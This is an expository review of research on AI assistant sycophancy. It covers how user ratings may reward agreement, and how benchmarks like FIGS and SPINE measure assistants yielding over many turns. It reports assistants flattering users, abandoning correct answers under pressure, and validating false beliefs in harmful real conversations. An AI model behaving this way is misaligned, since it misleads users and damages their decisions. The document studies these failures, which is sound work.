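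There are at least two other explanations. Every chat began with the human typing "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly greetings, which give a rater little to judge. Also, a rater who has grown tired of a chatbot by the sixth reply may mark that reply harshly, in which case the late marks predict the final score because they already contain an overall verdict. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting the marks and the final score on the same screen may have made them more alike.

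Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, studied 40 text conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five outside raters per conversation scored three selected replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page and could not go back to change the earlier scores. A successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more in the overall rating than success in earlier turns, though the paper gives no figure for the difference. *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems* (2023), by the same researchers, extended the work to 200 conversations. Both the relevance of a reply and the rater's satisfaction with it correlated more strongly with the overall rating for the last of the three replies than for the first two.

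A better explanation than poor memory is that the last turns determined whether the seeker got the film they wanted. The raters had just read and scored the replies, so poor memory is unlikely. Around one in ten of their comments mentioned late success, such as a good recommendation at the very end. In the larger study, 61.5% of the conversations that failed to produce a suitable suggestion within three exchanges still got a satisfactory overall rating. Raters forgave a slow start if the seeker got a film in the end.

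That is a sensible way to judge a search for a film, but it works less well for advice, because the conversation can end before anyone knows whether the advice was good. The bike-shop conversation ends with a clear but wrong answer to the man's question, so a rater who looks for task completion will find it.

Chu and colleagues found the reverse. They predicted a conversation's overall score from the scores of its turns, using a formula that could weight turns by position, and it worked best when early turns counted for more. This would fit the proposal in the previous section that people give more weight to beginnings when they judge an experience as information. But the analysis seems to have used outsiders' scores for the turns, and the effect was small. With users' own scores, a plain average correctly picked the better-rated of two conversations by the same user 86.6% of the time, and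 weighting the turns by position raised that to 87.8%.

These conversations had only about three replies each, so the plain average's strong performance is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems. The last reply makes up about a third of the average, and so does the worst one. In a ten-turn conversation, each reply would make up only a tenth, so the peak-end rule's predictions could differ much more from the average's.

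One study tested the full peak-end rule on conversations between people and found no sign of it. *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations* (Uno, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used three-minute video calls in which people looked for a partner for a later task. Afterwards they rated the situation, including how far their interests conflicted and who had more power, but not how much they had enjoyed the call. Nobody had scored the calls moment by moment, so Uno used a small language model (Llama 2 7B) to estimate from the transcripts how the speaker would have rated the situation after each utterance.

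The average of the estimated peak and end predicted the final ratings worse than guessing the mean rating for everyone. A version that learned its own weights for the peak and the end did no better than that guess. But the average of all the estimated moments failed as well, and the estimates were poor. The model often gave the same answer to a question throughout a call. Even when it read a whole call and estimated the final ratings directly, its errors were larger than from guessing the mean. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about how people remember conversations. Uno blames much of the failure on the estimated scores.

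### Bad moments, endings, or both

The studies give some support to both effects. People rate a conversation much lower if it contains a poor reply, and in some settings they give extra weight to the last reply. The evidence on poor replies comes from users of real assistants and shows a large difference, but a poor reply also lowers the conversation's average quality, and the studies haven't separated the two effects. The evidence for endings is weaker because one study suggests the opposite and the other results can be explained without memory. None of this shows that users of AI assistants follow the full peak-end rule. In the meta-analysis of other experiences, the rule predicted ratings only about as well as the average did.

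Whether ratings favor sycophantic drift depends largely on which effect is stronger. Users who went only by the last reply would give the drifting conversation B a 9, the steady conversation A a 6 and the late correction C a 4. Users who went only by the worst reply would give A a 6, B a 5 and C a 2. Sensitivity to bad moments would therefore put the steady assistant ahead of the drifting one, whose early frankness would lower its rating slightly. Both kinds of user would put C last, so an assistant would be penalized for admitting late in a conversation that it had been too encouraging.

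An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the average constant. People would work through ten separate questions with an assistant, such as ten small decisions about a holiday, so that a bad answer to one doesn't ruin the next. Most replies would score 6 for pleasure, on the same invented scale as before. Some people would get one bad reply, scored 2, and others four dull ones, scored 5 each, which lowers the average by the same amount. The researchers would also vary whether the weak replies come early or at the end. The peak-end column uses the previous section's formula, with equal weights.

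| Condition | Average | Worst reply | Last reply | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak replies | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One bad reply, turn 4 | 5.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| One bad reply, turn 10 | 5.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four dull replies, turns 2 to 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Four dull replies, turns 7 to 10 | 5.6 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

If users average the quality of the replies, all four conditions with weak replies should get the same rating. If a bad moment has extra weight, a bad reply in turn 4 should lower the rating more than four dull replies in turns 2 to 5, even though both conversations end equally well. If endings have extra weight, a bad reply should lower the rating more in turn 10 than in turn 4.

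The people who rate whole conversations shouldn't also score the individual replies, since that might change their overall ratings. A separate group could score the replies as they arrive, to check that the bad ones are as bad as intended. The conversation length also has to be fixed, or people will add turns to repair a bad answer. In some conversations, the last question should be trivial, with every important decision already made. If a bad final reply lowers the rating as much in these conversations as in the others, users are giving weight to the ending itself. If it lowers the rating only a little, they were probably judging whether they got what they came for.

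The experiment would need about 400 people in each condition, or 2,000 in all, to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points. This assumes that overall ratings have a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale, as ratings of single aspects did in the study by Suh and colleagues. Recruiting that many people would be a large undertaking for a laboratory, but a company with millions of users would need only a small fraction of them.

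The experiment would also need a version with pleasant moments, because the argument about drift depends on them and Suh and colleagues tested only poor replies. In a ten-turn conversation where every other reply scores 6, one delightful reply scored 10 raises the average to 6.4, and so do four pleasant replies scored 7. If users rate the conversation with the delightful reply higher, and rate it highest when that reply comes last, then an assistant can raise its rating more by praising the user heavily once at the end than by being slightly more pleasant for much of the conversation.

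## What a rating measures when the assistant agrees with the user

Even if users remembered every conversation perfectly, their ratings could mislead a developer, because how pleasant a conversation was is weak evidence of whether the assistant did a good job. Premise 1 concerns errors of memory, whereas Premise 2 concerns what users enjoyed in the first place. Premise 2 is that agreement pleases people, so they don't lower their ratings for it.

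The drifting conversation B outscores the steady conversation A by 3 points under the peak-end rule and by 0.4 under an accurate average. B would still lead if users remembered their conversations accurately, because the man with the bike shop really did enjoy his more.

The two faults need different remedies. A developer worried about memory can ask for a rating of each reply as it arrives, or show the transcript beside the star rating. Neither would help with B, because the man would give a thumbs up to the reply that told him to sign. To catch that reply, the developer needs a different question, a different judge, or a way to give the man information he lacks.

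One way to separate poor memory from a preference for agreement is to have people rate a single reply. They then have no series of moments to misremember, so if they still favour unwarranted agreement, something else is the cause.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In the first two, 1,605 people each imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants didn't know the forum's verdict. Each read one reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum.

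In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a disapproving model. Their answers afterwards are in effect a rating of the whole conversation. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined quarrels, first experiment | Imagined quarrels, second experiment | Live chats about real conflicts |
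|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People preferred the sycophantic reply even when they judged only one reply, so memory can't explain the preference. In the live chats, the gain in rated quality was modest, equivalent to about 0.3 stars on a five-star scale. The same chats changed how participants saw their own conduct by more than twice as much, and a developer who had only the ratings would have missed that change. People's letters to the other person in the conflict also differed: 75% of those whose assistant had disapproved of their conduct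 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose assistant had agreed with them.

Changing the survey question may not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate quality, not enjoyment, and people still rated the agreeing responses higher. A person who leaves a conversation more convinced that they were right will naturally trust the judgment of an assistant that agreed with them. Their rating is sincere, but it reflects beliefs that the assistant helped to form. Asking the man with the bike shop "Was this good advice?" has the same weakness, because by turn 10 he thinks the shop will work.

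A friendly tone doesn't explain the result either. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues made half of the replies warm and human-like and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on how much participants felt they were in the right, but agreeing with participants increased their trust in the adviser's integrity less when the replies were warm. In the second experiment, people rated a reply higher when they thought a person had written it, but agreement swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

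Users of one online forum agreed that the person in each imagined quarrel had behaved badly, but other people might not have, and participants had nothing at stake. In the live chats about real quarrels, participants did have a stake, but nobody had judged who was right. Some of them presumably deserved the support they got, and a high rating from those people wasn't a mistake.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The difference in ratings may therefore come from users liking agreement, disliking being told off, or both. The claim about training holds only if users rate sycophancy above the alternatives a developer would realistically consider, and flat disapproval is rarely one of them.

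### How much agreement users reward

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a milder comparison. In one of its experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Users rated the sycophantic assistant 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support, which means validating people and recognizing their strengths. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. A single star rating combines judgments of support and advice, so it wouldn't show that the sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher only for support.

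In another experiment from the same work, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

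However, most people use the default assistant, which is already fairly agreeable, rather than one instructed to be neutral. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and remain respectful. The mildly sycophantic version had to acknowledge the user's view first and disagree very gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

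Naveed and Fain first tested all four versions without human users. In one test, the model answered a factual question and a simulated user then repeatedly pushed for a different, incorrect answer. In another, the model responded to personal questions and statements, and a grader checked whether it accepted the user's assumptions. They then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated the assistant on five-point scales.

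| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20% | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 50% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 59% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 72% | +0.52 |

The instructions changed whether the model would stick to a correct answer, but not how much it knew. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general-knowledge test with no pressure from a user. Users were least satisfied with the version that stuck to correct answers most reliably. They also found it less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the default.

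But neither sycophantic version earned higher ratings than the default. The strongly sycophantic one was so compliant that it ended up with the wrong answer more than nine times out of ten. If users simply rewarded agreement, it should have received the highest ratings.

A small reward could have gone undetected. With about 50 people per version, the margins of error were around 0.3 points, and the default's average satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score. A much larger experiment makes such a reward less likely, at least for some kinds of decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people each worked through ten problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Before some of the decisions, they chatted for a few minutes with either a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary assistants or a more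 sycophantic one. Of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% favoured the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

The extra sycophancy slightly lowered ratings, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. It also reduced the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%. The researchers put that last answer into effect for a random 1% of participants, so it had consequences. These differences are tiny, but they come from about 10,000 conversations. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want.

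The results seem contradictory because the studies compared sycophantic assistants with different baselines. Cheng and colleagues report that the sycophantic model in their live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did. Their participants were therefore choosing between something like an ordinary assistant and a disapproving one, a choice similar to that between the default and objective versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In both cases, participants favored the ordinary level of agreement. The studies that found no reward for sycophancy tested assistants that were more sycophantic than that.

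So users seem to give lower ratings to an assistant that is much franker than the default, but no higher ratings to one that is more agreeable than the default. The drifting conversation, B, would still score higher than A, but by less. Suppose the man's pleasure in B levels off at 7 from turn 7 onwards instead of climbing to 9. His average falls from 6.4 to 6.1, still just above A's 6.0, and his peak-end score falls from 9 to 7, still above A's 6. Most of B's gain comes when the assistant goes from frank to agreeable, before it starts gushing. None of these experiments tested that change directly, because each assistant had the same instructions throughout.

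The subject of the conversation probably matters too. The researchers who found no demand for extra sycophancy warn that it may have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved. A person has little pride invested in a tax estimate, but the man has wanted the bike shop since he was twenty, so his case is closer to the personal conflicts.

### When approval is deserved

A high usefulness rating for a somewhat sycophantic assistant can be correct. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on problems that had a right answer, compared with no conversation. The chatbot mostly argued for people's initial leanings, but on average it moved them away from those leanings. The researchers think it supplied enough useful information to outweigh the bias.

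The ratings also partly reflected the quality of the help. People rated chats with the newer GPT-5.2 as more useful than chats with GPT-4o by 0.18 points, a difference nearly three times as large as the drop caused by extra sycophancy.

It is also unclear whether users who rated the objective GPT-5.4-mini lower overlooked anything. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and satisfaction in policy discussions, so the people who gave the ratings never saw the model abandon a correct answer. There is no correct answer to whether a four-day week should become standard. A person who tires of an assistant that keeps criticizing their opinion about plastic hasn't shown that they prefer false answers. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which change users disliked.

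They also had 198 other people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise. The final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback. The emails were simple, a complaint about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and a harder task might have shown a difference. But here frank feedback produced no measurable improvement that ratings should have reflected.

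### Thumbs on real conversations

People in experiments discuss what the researchers ask them to and usually rate every conversation. In the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, users brought their own concerns and chose whether to rate. The study used 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up.

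A language model classified each conversation by how likely it was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation could put beliefs at risk if Claude confirmed that a user's colleagues were conspiring against them. It could put value judgments at risk if Claude called a user's partner "toxic" and the user accepted this without question. It could put actions at risk if Claude wrote all of a user's romantic messages word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, so the difference isn't just because people discussing relationships give higher ratings than people debugging code.

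Sharma and colleagues also looked in the transcripts for signs that the risk of distortion had led to actual harm. Approval was still above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their value judgments or actions had gone against their own values. The researchers' explanation is that signs of distorted judgments and actions often include regret, while people can adopt a false belief without realizing it.

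This is what one would expect if ratings measure the wrong thing, since a user who has come to believe something false has no reason to mark down the assistant that confirmed it. But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified harm. They counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the assistant's influence, and someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The signs of false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. To some extent, then, the result reflects grateful users giving higher ratings than regretful ones, though it does show that people can be grateful for having been misled.

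Sharma and colleagues are cautious about drawing further conclusions. Users who click thumbs up or down are self-selected and may do so mainly after very good or very bad conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply at the same point, although the experiments do provide that kind of comparison. There may also be survivorship bias. Many of the severe cases ran to dozens of exchanges, and a user who dislikes being told they are a prophet will probably object or leave long before that. The remaining long conversations would then come mostly from people who enjoy them.

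Not all of this is sycophancy, either. Unwarranted validation was the most common way Claude put users' beliefs at risk, but writing someone's love letters for them is closer to taking over than to agreeing. The safest conclusion is the researchers' own, that if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, the thumbs ratings should have reflected it. That supports the weaker form of premise 2, in which users fail to penalise sycophancy. The evidence that they reward it comes from the experiments, and applies only up to about the default level of sycophancy.

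### Whether users want to be agreed with

A preference for unwarranted agreement may be deliberate, though the argument so far has treated it as a mistake. Some people know the facts and want encouragement, and others would rather leave a decision to someone they trust. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let another person lead. They consider it harmful when it gives people false beliefs or leads them to judgments and actions that don't fit their values.

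Some users say agreement was what they needed. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice on health and relationships, some participants valued the affirmation because they had no comparable support from other people. Others complained that chatbots were "pandering" or "too pro-me". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar division in users' posts about ChatGPT. Some credit validation with real improvements in their mental health, while others felt harmed once they recognized it. A five-star rating from a user who found validation helpful may accurately reflect that they got what they came for.

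When asked in general terms, people tend to say they want something other than agreement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 228 people considered a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would want from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted emotional support and validation much more from people, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Still, a general statement made in advance doesn't automatically outweigh a choice made after trying the alternatives, since many of these people may not have known that an assistant could make them feel understood.

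A better test would be to show users what the assistant left out. After the bike-shop conversation, a researcher could remind the man of the gap in rentals, show him a frank answer to his last question, and ask him to rate the conversation again. If he already knew the numbers were bad and wanted encouragement, his rating should hardly change. If it drops, his first rating depended on thinking the advice was better than it was. The researcher needn't wait to see whether the shop fails, which depends partly on luck.

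Asking about comfort and advice separately would also help. A user who knowingly wants comfort should rate the assistant high for support and ordinary for advice. The 391 people who discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant answered this way. But participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues also rated the sycophantic model higher for quality and competence, which looks more like error.

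How people use the advice reveals more than how they rate it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those with a sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one, and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Someone who treats the agreement only as comfort has no reason to follow the advice. By the end of the trial, the people with the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives away from it (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), an effect they could hardly have taken into account when they rated each conversation.

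Researchers could also let people choose an honestly labelled style in advance for a particular question. The 500 people who tried three assistants chose between unlabelled ones, so their choice shows what they liked, not what they would have endorsed after reading a description. If people asked for the agreeable style after a bereavement and the frank one before signing a lease, that would be good evidence that they had considered what they wanted, and a developer could judge each conversation against the style the user had requested. If they then gave the frank assistant fewer stars for the lease conversation, the rating would conflict with their own request.

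## How sycophancy changes over a conversation, and how the change is measured

Premise 3 is that sycophancy grows as a conversation goes on. Testing it requires a score for every reply, or at least a record of where in the conversation the assistant gave in. Three research groups published such measurements in 2026, all using AI models both to play the user and to do the scoring.

### What counts as drift

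Drift is a downward trend in the candour scores of successive replies. The usual measure of a trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores:

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(cₜ − c̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t is the turn number, cₜ is the candour score in that turn, and t̄ and c̄ are their averages. For the bike-shop conversation (B), both averages are 5.5. The numerator is −55.5 and the denominator is 82.5, so candour falls by about 0.67 points a turn.

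The slope alone doesn't identify drift, as the table shows. It adds three invented patterns to conversations A, B and C.

| Pattern | Candour, turns 1 to 10 | Mean | Slope | Largest fall in one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady frankness (A) | 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant sycophancy | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single capitulation | 8 8 8 8 8 8 3 3 3 3 | 6.0 | −0.73 | 5 |
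| Drift (B) | 8 8 7 7 6 5 5 4 3 2 | 5.5 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Drift, then correction (C) | 8 8 7 7 6 5 5 4 8 8 | 6.6 | −0.13 | 1 |
| Justified change of mind | 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that flatters equally throughout and one that is frank throughout both have a slope of zero, and only the mean distinguishes them. A conversation with a single capitulation has a steeper slope than B, even though its scores stay level for six turns and then fall in one. The largest one-turn fall distinguishes those two. In C, the slope was −0.60 over the first eight turns, but the late correction brings the overall slope close to zero, so it also helps to plot the scores.

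In the last row, the man returns with a signed contract. The assistant's verdict changes from "don't sign" to "sign", but its candour stays at 8 because the evidence has changed. Candour can be scored this way only if the scorer judges each reply against the evidence available at that point. A scorer who recorded only how far the assistant agreed with the man would see agreement rise here as it does in B.

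### Where failures fall in a conversation

The scoring rules in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) draw this distinction. Suppose a team lead thinks a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the assistant says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead insists without new evidence and the assistant then calls the delay deliberate, it breaks a rule against yielding to pressure. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the assistant breaks another rule by refusing to change its verdict. A separate rule covers an assistant that accepts the accusation in its first reply because it assumes a team lead must know best.

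The researchers tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. In each, the simulated user sent five messages, following a plan but reacting to what the assistant wrote. A judge model then read the transcript, scored its worst moment from 1 (a pass) to 4, and quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. With an ordinary system prompt, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6-Astra failed 27% of the scenarios and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49%.

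The first reply accounted for 6% of the quoted failures, and the next four accounted for 17%, 20%, 26% and 31%. The last two replies together had 57% of the failures, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. Later failures were also more serious. Scores of 3 or 4 went to 14% of the failures in the first reply and 28–31% of those in the third, fourth and fifth.

Pulipaka and colleagues point out that these figures set an upper limit on how late sycophancy starts. The judge quoted the clearest failure, which may not be the first. An assistant that gives a little ground in its second reply and much more in its fifth would count as failing in the fifth, as would one that holds firm for four replies and then gives in completely. The quotations can't show which happened more often.

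A system prompt that put accuracy first cut the failure rates to between 0.8% and 22%. The remaining failures still came late, with 63% in the last two replies. A developer who makes an assistant give in less often may therefore not change when in the conversation it gives in.

The researchers scored empathy separately from sycophancy, by whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared. People often disclose more as a conversation goes on, and when the man says he has wanted a bike shop since he was twenty, a kind word about it is a reasonable response. A scale that counted kindness as sycophancy would therefore show a rise even if the advice stayed the same. Failures of empathy also followed a different pattern from sycophancy, with more than a third occurring in the first reply. Under the accuracy prompt, they became more common in all eight models, rising from 0.9% to 15.5%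 for GPT-6-Astra. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would miss this increase.

### Pressure over 25 turns

Five messages is a short test of how an assistant handles a persistent user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies pressure for as many as 25 turns. Its simulated user sincerely believes something false, such as a wrong explanation of how traffic lights detect waiting cars, and never concedes. The user sends one new sentence each turn, choosing from 24 tactics that include citing a trusted source and complaining that the correction made them feel stupid.

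A judge scores each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). The run ends when the assistant collapses, which means it asserts the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. When the simulated user insisted that traffic lights weigh the cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro still held firm in turn 9 but collapsed in turn 12.

The table gives the percentage of runs that had collapsed by turns 5, 10 and 25. Each model faced 100 questions built on false facts and 100 built on stereotypes.

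| Model | Facts, 5 turns | Facts, 10 turns | Facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 10 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 57 | 70 | 90 | 17 | 27 | 44 |
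| Olmo-3-7B Think | 57 | 70 | 88 | 25 | 45 | 62 |

The two small Olmo models never stated the correct fact in 37 of their 100 runs on false facts. Tang and colleagues count those runs as collapses in turn 1. For the four commercial models, the number of such runs was between 2 and 8.

A test that stopped after five turns would have missed many failures. But these percentages are cumulative, so they can only go up, and their rise alone isn't evidence of drift in the sense of a slope. An assistant with a constant 5% chance of collapsing in each turn would reach 23% after five turns and 72% after 25 without becoming any weaker. If assistants wear down, the risk should grow among the conversations where they haven't yet collapsed. On false facts, the share of these remaining conversations that collapsed rose from 51% in the first five turns to 86% in the next five for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fits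 wearing down. It fell from 42% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and hardly changed for the other two commercial models. In every block of five turns after turn 10, the share was lower for all four models than in either of the first two blocks. That doesn't prove they grew firmer, since the facts they were least sure of probably dropped out early.

The scores for individual replies are better suited to testing for drift, but falling scores did not reliably predict a collapse, because assistants sometimes recovered. GPT-5.6 Terra held out to the end on 35 of the false facts, but in 31 of those runs its position had at some point dropped sharply or stayed weak for at least two turns. A smooth decline like the one in conversation B may be less typical than a series of dips, some of which end in collapse.

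The assistant's score fell most often when the simulated user made an emotional appeal. This happened in 44% of such turns, compared with 22% for flat disagreement and 20% for arguments that misused logic. The man with the bike shop makes the same kind of appeal when he talks about his old ambition. Forgetting seems a less likely cause, because in the four models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question.

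### Changes of verdict, and sycophancy from the start

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* has the most direct record of how verdicts change from reply to reply. Its simulated users discussed contested claims, such as whether Brazil should create a wealth tax. Of the 289 conversations with a verdict for every turn, only 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout. Of those where the user took a side, 44% drifted to that side.

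When users kept asking for the assistant's opinion, 22% of first replies sided with them, rising to 71% by the fifth reply. When users argued their case without asking for an opinion, the share started at 41% and rose to 78%. The researchers conclude that sycophancy appears immediately in debate but develops gradually under direct questioning.

Some of those early matches could reflect the assistants' own views. The simulated users were split between supporters and opponents of each claim, so an assistant with a fixed opinion on everything would match about half of them. However, when a neutral user explored both sides, only 8% of first replies favoured either side. The assistants therefore probably agreed with supporters and opponents because of what those users had said.

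A change of verdict might also be a fair response to good arguments, and the count of drifting conversations doesn't distinguish this from sycophancy. But when users argued, the median assistant among the 13 sided with both the supporter and the opponent of the same claim on 79% of topics, which the balance of evidence can't justify. The rate ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick, so giving way under argument isn't inevitable.

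Other evidence also suggests that sycophancy can appear before users apply pressure. In the scenarios run by Pulipaka and colleagues, 17% of the failures that involved a biased first judgment came in the first reply, compared with 2% of those that involved yielding to pressure. In some real conversations, sycophancy may already be so common that it has little room to increase. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy.

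That is a high level, but it doesn't show a trend. It also comes from people who came forward because things had gone badly. Some of the markers are mild. One was restating what the user had just said, which the chatbots did in 36% of their messages, so the share that would meet a stricter definition of sycophancy is probably lower. But if an assistant flatters someone in most of its messages, a search for growing sycophancy could miss the worst cases.

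### Simulated users and model judges

The simulated users were designed to keep pressing the assistant. The one that argued about contested claims followed a plan to increase the pressure over five turns, and Tang and colleagues did not allow theirs to concede. Sycophancy could therefore rise because the pressure rose, even if the assistant was no easier to sway in turn 5 than in turn 1. To test whether the assistant becomes easier to sway, a researcher would have to apply the same pressure at different points in otherwise similar conversations.

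Pressure may not be the whole explanation. In the milder scenarios that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote, the user was meant to give one gentle hint early on and then stay calm and receptive. The assistants failed these almost as often as the scenarios with insistent users and serious stakes (46.5% against 48.6%). However, this comparison doesn't show how late in the conversation they failed.

Results can also depend on how the user is simulated. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns on 50% of the false facts when the simulated user adapted to its replies, but on only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. In *FIGS*, changing the simulated user made little difference to the sycophancy rates. None of these users had a real decision to make, and a real person might accept the first answer, change the subject or close the window.

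The judges' ratings match people's fairly well. Scores from the judge in *FIGS* matched human scores at least as closely as human raters matched each other. A person who checked 100 replies from *SPINE* agreed with its judge on 88%, although Claude Sonnet 5 served as the judge, the simulated user and one of the models under test. Small errors still matter when a result depends on several verdicts in a row. In the opinion conversations, rewording the judge's instructions changed 8% of its verdicts. If such errors were independent, they could make nearly a fifth of truly constant five-verdict sequences look inconsistent, so the real share of stable conversations may be somewhat above 31.5%.

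Results from single conversations are much less reliable than averages. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same sycophancy scenarios three times, 49–62% of the scenarios got the same pass or fail each time, depending on the assistant, while overall failure rates moved by 3–5 percentage points. It is therefore safer to say that an assistant tends to give in to users late in a conversation than to say that this tendency explains what happened in a particular one.

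Premise 3 therefore has good support for users who keep pressing a view, but much less for users who don't, such as someone asking for a recipe. The share of ordinary conversations that drift is still unknown, because nobody can estimate it from tests designed to make assistants fail.

### Why one number hides a trend

A single score can't show drift, even when the drift is real. Conversation B has a mean candour of 5.5. The same conversation in reverse, with a slope of +0.67, has the same mean, as does a conversation in which the assistant scores 5.5 in every turn. A user who noticed every change would still have only one star rating to report both the level and the direction, so three stars might mean "mediocre throughout" or "excellent, then terrible".

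*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) gives an example from real ratings, though of quality rather than sycophancy. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to each scripted reply in a 23-turn negotiation exercise written by people. Thirty-eight people rated the two versions, and the paper reports no significant difference in average ratings on five of six qualities. But the model's replies fell further behind as the exercise went on. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the gap widened by 0.029 points a turn, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last.

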